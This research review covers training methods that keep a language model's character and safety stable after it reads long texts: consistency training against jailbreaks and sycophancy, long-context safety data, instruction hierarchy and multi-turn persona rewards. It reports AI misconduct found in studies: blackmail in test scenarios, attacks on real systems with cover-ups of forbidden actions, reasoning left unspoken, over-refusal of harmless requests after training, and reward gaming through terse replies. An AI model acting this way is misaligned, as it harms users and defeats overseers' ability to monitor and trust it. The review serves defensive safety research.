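The replies in the advice data had to be good as well as harmless. Claude rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The researchers think the advice data works because it teaches reasons, which apply more widely than any single action.

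In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues lowered a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards, did not undo such gains.

None of these experiments tested a model after it had read a long document, but the researchers' explanation of the original misbehaviour is relevant to that case. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that outside such chats, the model fell back on what pre-training had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A 300-page novel contains plenty of drama, and a question that follows one may be just as unlike the training chats as these scenarios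 were.

They partly filled the gap by adding more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed to some of the training chats. Performance on the dilemmas then improved faster during training, although the users' requests had not changed. A developer could try the same approach for reading by placing a harmless, irrelevant book before some of the requests used in safety training.

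A later statement from the same company, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is more pessimistic. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This partly agrees with Kutasov and colleagues, who had narrow failures too. But Lindsey was writing seven months after they published, when Anthropic had already applied their better methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is a general assessment, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to treat the advice data as an unusual success until someone repeats it for other kinds of behaviour.

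### Training on the model's own plain answer

Consistency training is the method that applies most directly to drift. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) add text to a clean prompt that should not affect the answer. For sycophancy, the added text says that the user prefers a certain wrong answer. For jailbreaks, it is meant to get the model to comply with a harmful request. They then train the model to respond to this wrapped prompt as it responds to the clean one.

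They compared two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, the model first answers the clean prompt. That answer becomes the target, y, and the model learns to produce it after the wrapped prompt:

*loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y)*

Here yᵢ is the target's i-th token, and the sum covers all of its tokens. The other version, activation consistency training (ACT), compares internal activity:

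*loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²*

Here h is the model's activity at one layer and token, h₀ is the original model's activity at the same layer and the corresponding token, and the bars give the distance between them. The average covers all layers, but only the shared tokens at the end of the two prompts.

Irpan and colleagues tested both versions on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two reduced sycophancy about equally, and BCT did so without lowering scores on a general knowledge test. They differed a lot on jailbreaks. The table shows averages for Gemini over two tests of each kind.

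| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the jailbreak tests, BCT cut the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model over-refuse, leaving a quarter of the harmless requests unanswered. Those requests were chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless look-alikes to the training data would fix the problem, but they did not try it.

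BCT suits a character that developers keep revising, because it takes its targets from the model being trained and so protects whatever character the model has at the time. Any stored examples of ideal replies may have gone out of date when OpenAI changed its Model Spec in October 2026, and training on outdated examples would move a model back towards its old character. For the same reason, if the model's answer to the plain prompt is bad, BCT makes it give that bad answer more reliably. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only prompts that the model already handled well.

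BCT could also mislead developers who monitor a model's internal activity. In Gemma 3 4B, the activity for the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart during BCT, even as the model learned to answer both alike. A developer who measured only that distance might conclude that the wrapping was affecting the model more than before.

### A training pair for the polemic

Irpan and colleagues added only hints and jailbreaks to their prompts, but a similar pair of prompts could be built for reading a book. The clean prompt would be the user's question about lending money to their brother. The wrapped prompt would contain the polemic, the request for a summary, the summary and then the same question. The target would be the advice the model gives without the polemic.

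As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the target answer has only three tokens. After reading the polemic, the untrained model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.1, so the loss is −log 0.1 = 2.3. If training raises them to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.58 and the loss falls to 0.55. Training preserves warmth and hedging because they are part of the target answer, even though the loss has no separate term for them.

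The same formula does harm when the book should change the answer. Suppose the user asks how many people died on the roads last year. Without the book, the model gives an older figure from memory, say 1,700, while the book gives 1,600. If the target is the model's answer without the book, the loss rewards 1,700 and penalises 1,600. Enough pairs like this would teach the model to ignore what it reads, so the developer first has to separate out the questions whose answers the book should change.

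| Question after the polemic | Should the plain answer be the target? |
|---|---|
| Should I lend my brother money? | Yes |
| Can you help me get into my brother's bank account? | Yes, if the plain answer is a refusal |
| How many people died on the roads last year? | No, because the book has newer figures |
| Should my town end free parking? | No, because the book may contain a good argument |
| Can you write a new chapter in the author's voice? | No, because the user wants a different manner |
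| What do people owe their families? | Doubtful, because the author's principle about burdening others could apply |

Leaving out the last four is necessary but may not be enough. A model trained only on pairs in which the book is irrelevant could learn to ignore books even when they matter. Irpan and colleagues similarly warn that models trained this way may learn to ignore too much.

One way around this would be to change the clean prompt for the road deaths question to the question plus one neutral sentence that gives the book's figure and says the author is partisan. The target would then include the new figure in the model's usual manner. Someone would still have to decide which parts of the book are relevant to each question, which is a matter of judgement for the parking question.

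ACT would apply its loss only to the user's question at the end, because that is the only part the two prompts share, so the model could still represent the author's scorn while it reads the book.

Training on whole books would take a lot of compute. Ten thousand pairs of 125,000 tokens each come to 1.25 billion tokens, more than 400 times the size of Kutasov and colleagues' advice data. Training on shorter texts would take much less compute, and it would be enough if it also protected the model's character after longer ones.

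### Does the training data have to be long?

Of the training methods covered here, only that of Huang, Liu and colleagues (November 2024) has been tested on long documents. They built a training set called *LongSafety*, which is separate from Lu and colleagues' test of the same name. The training set has 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens, each with a long context, a question and a safe reply. In five of its eight tasks, the context is harmless and only the question is misleading or harmful, as in the retrieval studies.

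The researchers trained small open models on up to 32,000 tokens at a time. They then asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts and counted how often it picked the safe and relevant response. The table compares several kinds of training data. In every row except the first, the researchers mixed that data with general long-context data unrelated to safety.

| Safety data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
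|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF, a short safety dataset | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails, a short safety dataset | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| *LongSafety* without the long contexts | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Full *LongSafety* | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that combining short safety data with general long-context data does not make a model safe in long contexts. The two ordinary safety datasets helped very little, which supports this conclusion. But the short version of the researchers' own tasks produced just over 60% of the full gain in both models, so most of the benefit came from training on the right tasks and the rest from the long contexts. This suggests that a developer training against drift could do much of the training with short extracts and use whole books for a small share of it.

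All six models trained on *LongSafety* improved on questions with harmless contexts, by 4 to 26 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 36.5% to 62.2%.

The evidence that the protection extends to longer texts is weaker. When the researchers raised the length limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, five of the six models still scored at least 5 points higher than before training. Llama 3.1 8B's gain shrank from 7.4 points to 1.4, which could be noise. However, the test texts averaged only about 42,000 tokens, so most were probably far below the higher limit.

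The models also only had to choose an option, which is easier than writing a safe reply. None of the tests measured tone or refusals of harmless requests. A model could do very well on them and still answer the question about the brother in the polemicist's voice.

### Training on levels of authority

OpenAI's ranking of instructions by authority works only if models learn to follow it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes how to train them to do so. When a lower-ranking message, such as a web page, contains an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, the model is trained to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. This is much the same idea as consistency training, but it applies to unauthorised instructions rather than to any irrelevant text.

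The polemic contains no instructions to the model, so this training has nothing to remove. The training could still help indirectly if it teaches the model to keep track of who is speaking. Gemini did use Liu and colleagues' warning that the material was untrusted, but Ye and colleagues found that models often rely on a text's style rather than its label.

An experimenter could test whether authority training indirectly protects manner as well as obedience by giving the model the same book once in the user's message and once in a tool result, which has less authority. If it does, the advice about the brother should change less when the book is in the tool result. A developer could also train manner directly, using documents written in a strong style and replies that keep to the model's own.

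### Rewarding consistency over a whole conversation

The methods so far mostly train on one reply at a time, but drift may depend on everything that came before. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for staying in character throughout a conversation. They wanted realistic simulated people for testing other AI systems, so they trained Llama 3.1 8B to play patients, students and chat partners. Ordinary models are bad at staying in such roles, and a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few turns.

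A model judge compared each line with the description of the character and gave it 1 if they were consistent and 0 if not. The consistency score is the average:

*consistency = number of consistent lines / number of lines*

If 16 of a patient's 20 lines fit the description, the score is 0.8. Reinforcement learning made rewarded lines more likely. At every turn the model received the whole conversation so far, so it also learned to stay in character late in a conversation.

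Consistency rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and it stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. The judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, or better, but the raters often disagreed among themselves.

The conversations contained no long documents, and the training worked against the models' default character because its cheerfulness kept making their portrayals of patients less convincing. A developer could use the same method to preserve the default character by replacing the patient description with one of the assistant and adding books to the conversations. The judge would then reward replies that still sound like the assistant after each book.

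A model could exploit that reward by saying very little, which would help it avoid inconsistency. Before training, Llama was less consistent than a Mistral model but wrote more complex replies, which Abdulhai and colleagues take as a hint of a trade-off between richness and stability. They also admit that their method may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion, such as a simulated patient improving in response to good therapy.

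### When a character is too stable

The same problem affects Maiya and colleagues' test of robustness. They counted a sarcastic model as robust if it stayed sarcastic after being told to drop the role-play and answer naturally. That is the right result if the instruction is an attack, but a user who has just had bad news may also ask a sarcastic assistant to stop joking, and then it is worse for the model to stay sarcastic. A model that keeps its default character despite instructions would also be of little use to operators who want to give it a persona.

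Any test of training against drift therefore needs two results. One is the share of unrelated questions on which the book makes no difference (a), and the other is the share of relevant questions on which the model makes proper use of it (b). Irpan and colleagues combined safety and helpfulness into a single score with the harmonic mean, which would also work here:

*score = 2ab / (a + b)*

A model that keeps 98% of its unrelated answers steady but uses the book properly only 40% of the time would score 0.57, below the ordinary average of 0.69. A model that reaches 90% on both measures would score 0.90, and one that ignores every book would score zero.

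A single score can still hide a choice that users would want to know about. Irpan and colleagues used their score to select the training settings for Gemini, and they say this is partly why BCT lowered helpfulness so much. Other settings gave smaller safety gains but fewer unnecessary refusals. It is better to publish both rates and let readers decide which matters more.

Developers could include the two rates in a new model's system card, the report on its abilities and risks published at release. The card would give these rates for several document lengths, along with how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests. The documents should differ in kind from those used in training, since Kutasov and colleagues found that a model can do well on the test that matches its training but not on others.

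Evaluators would also want to know why an answer changed, but asking the model may become less useful. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. If the polemic did affect such a model's advice about the loan, the model might not mention the polemic in its written reasoning.
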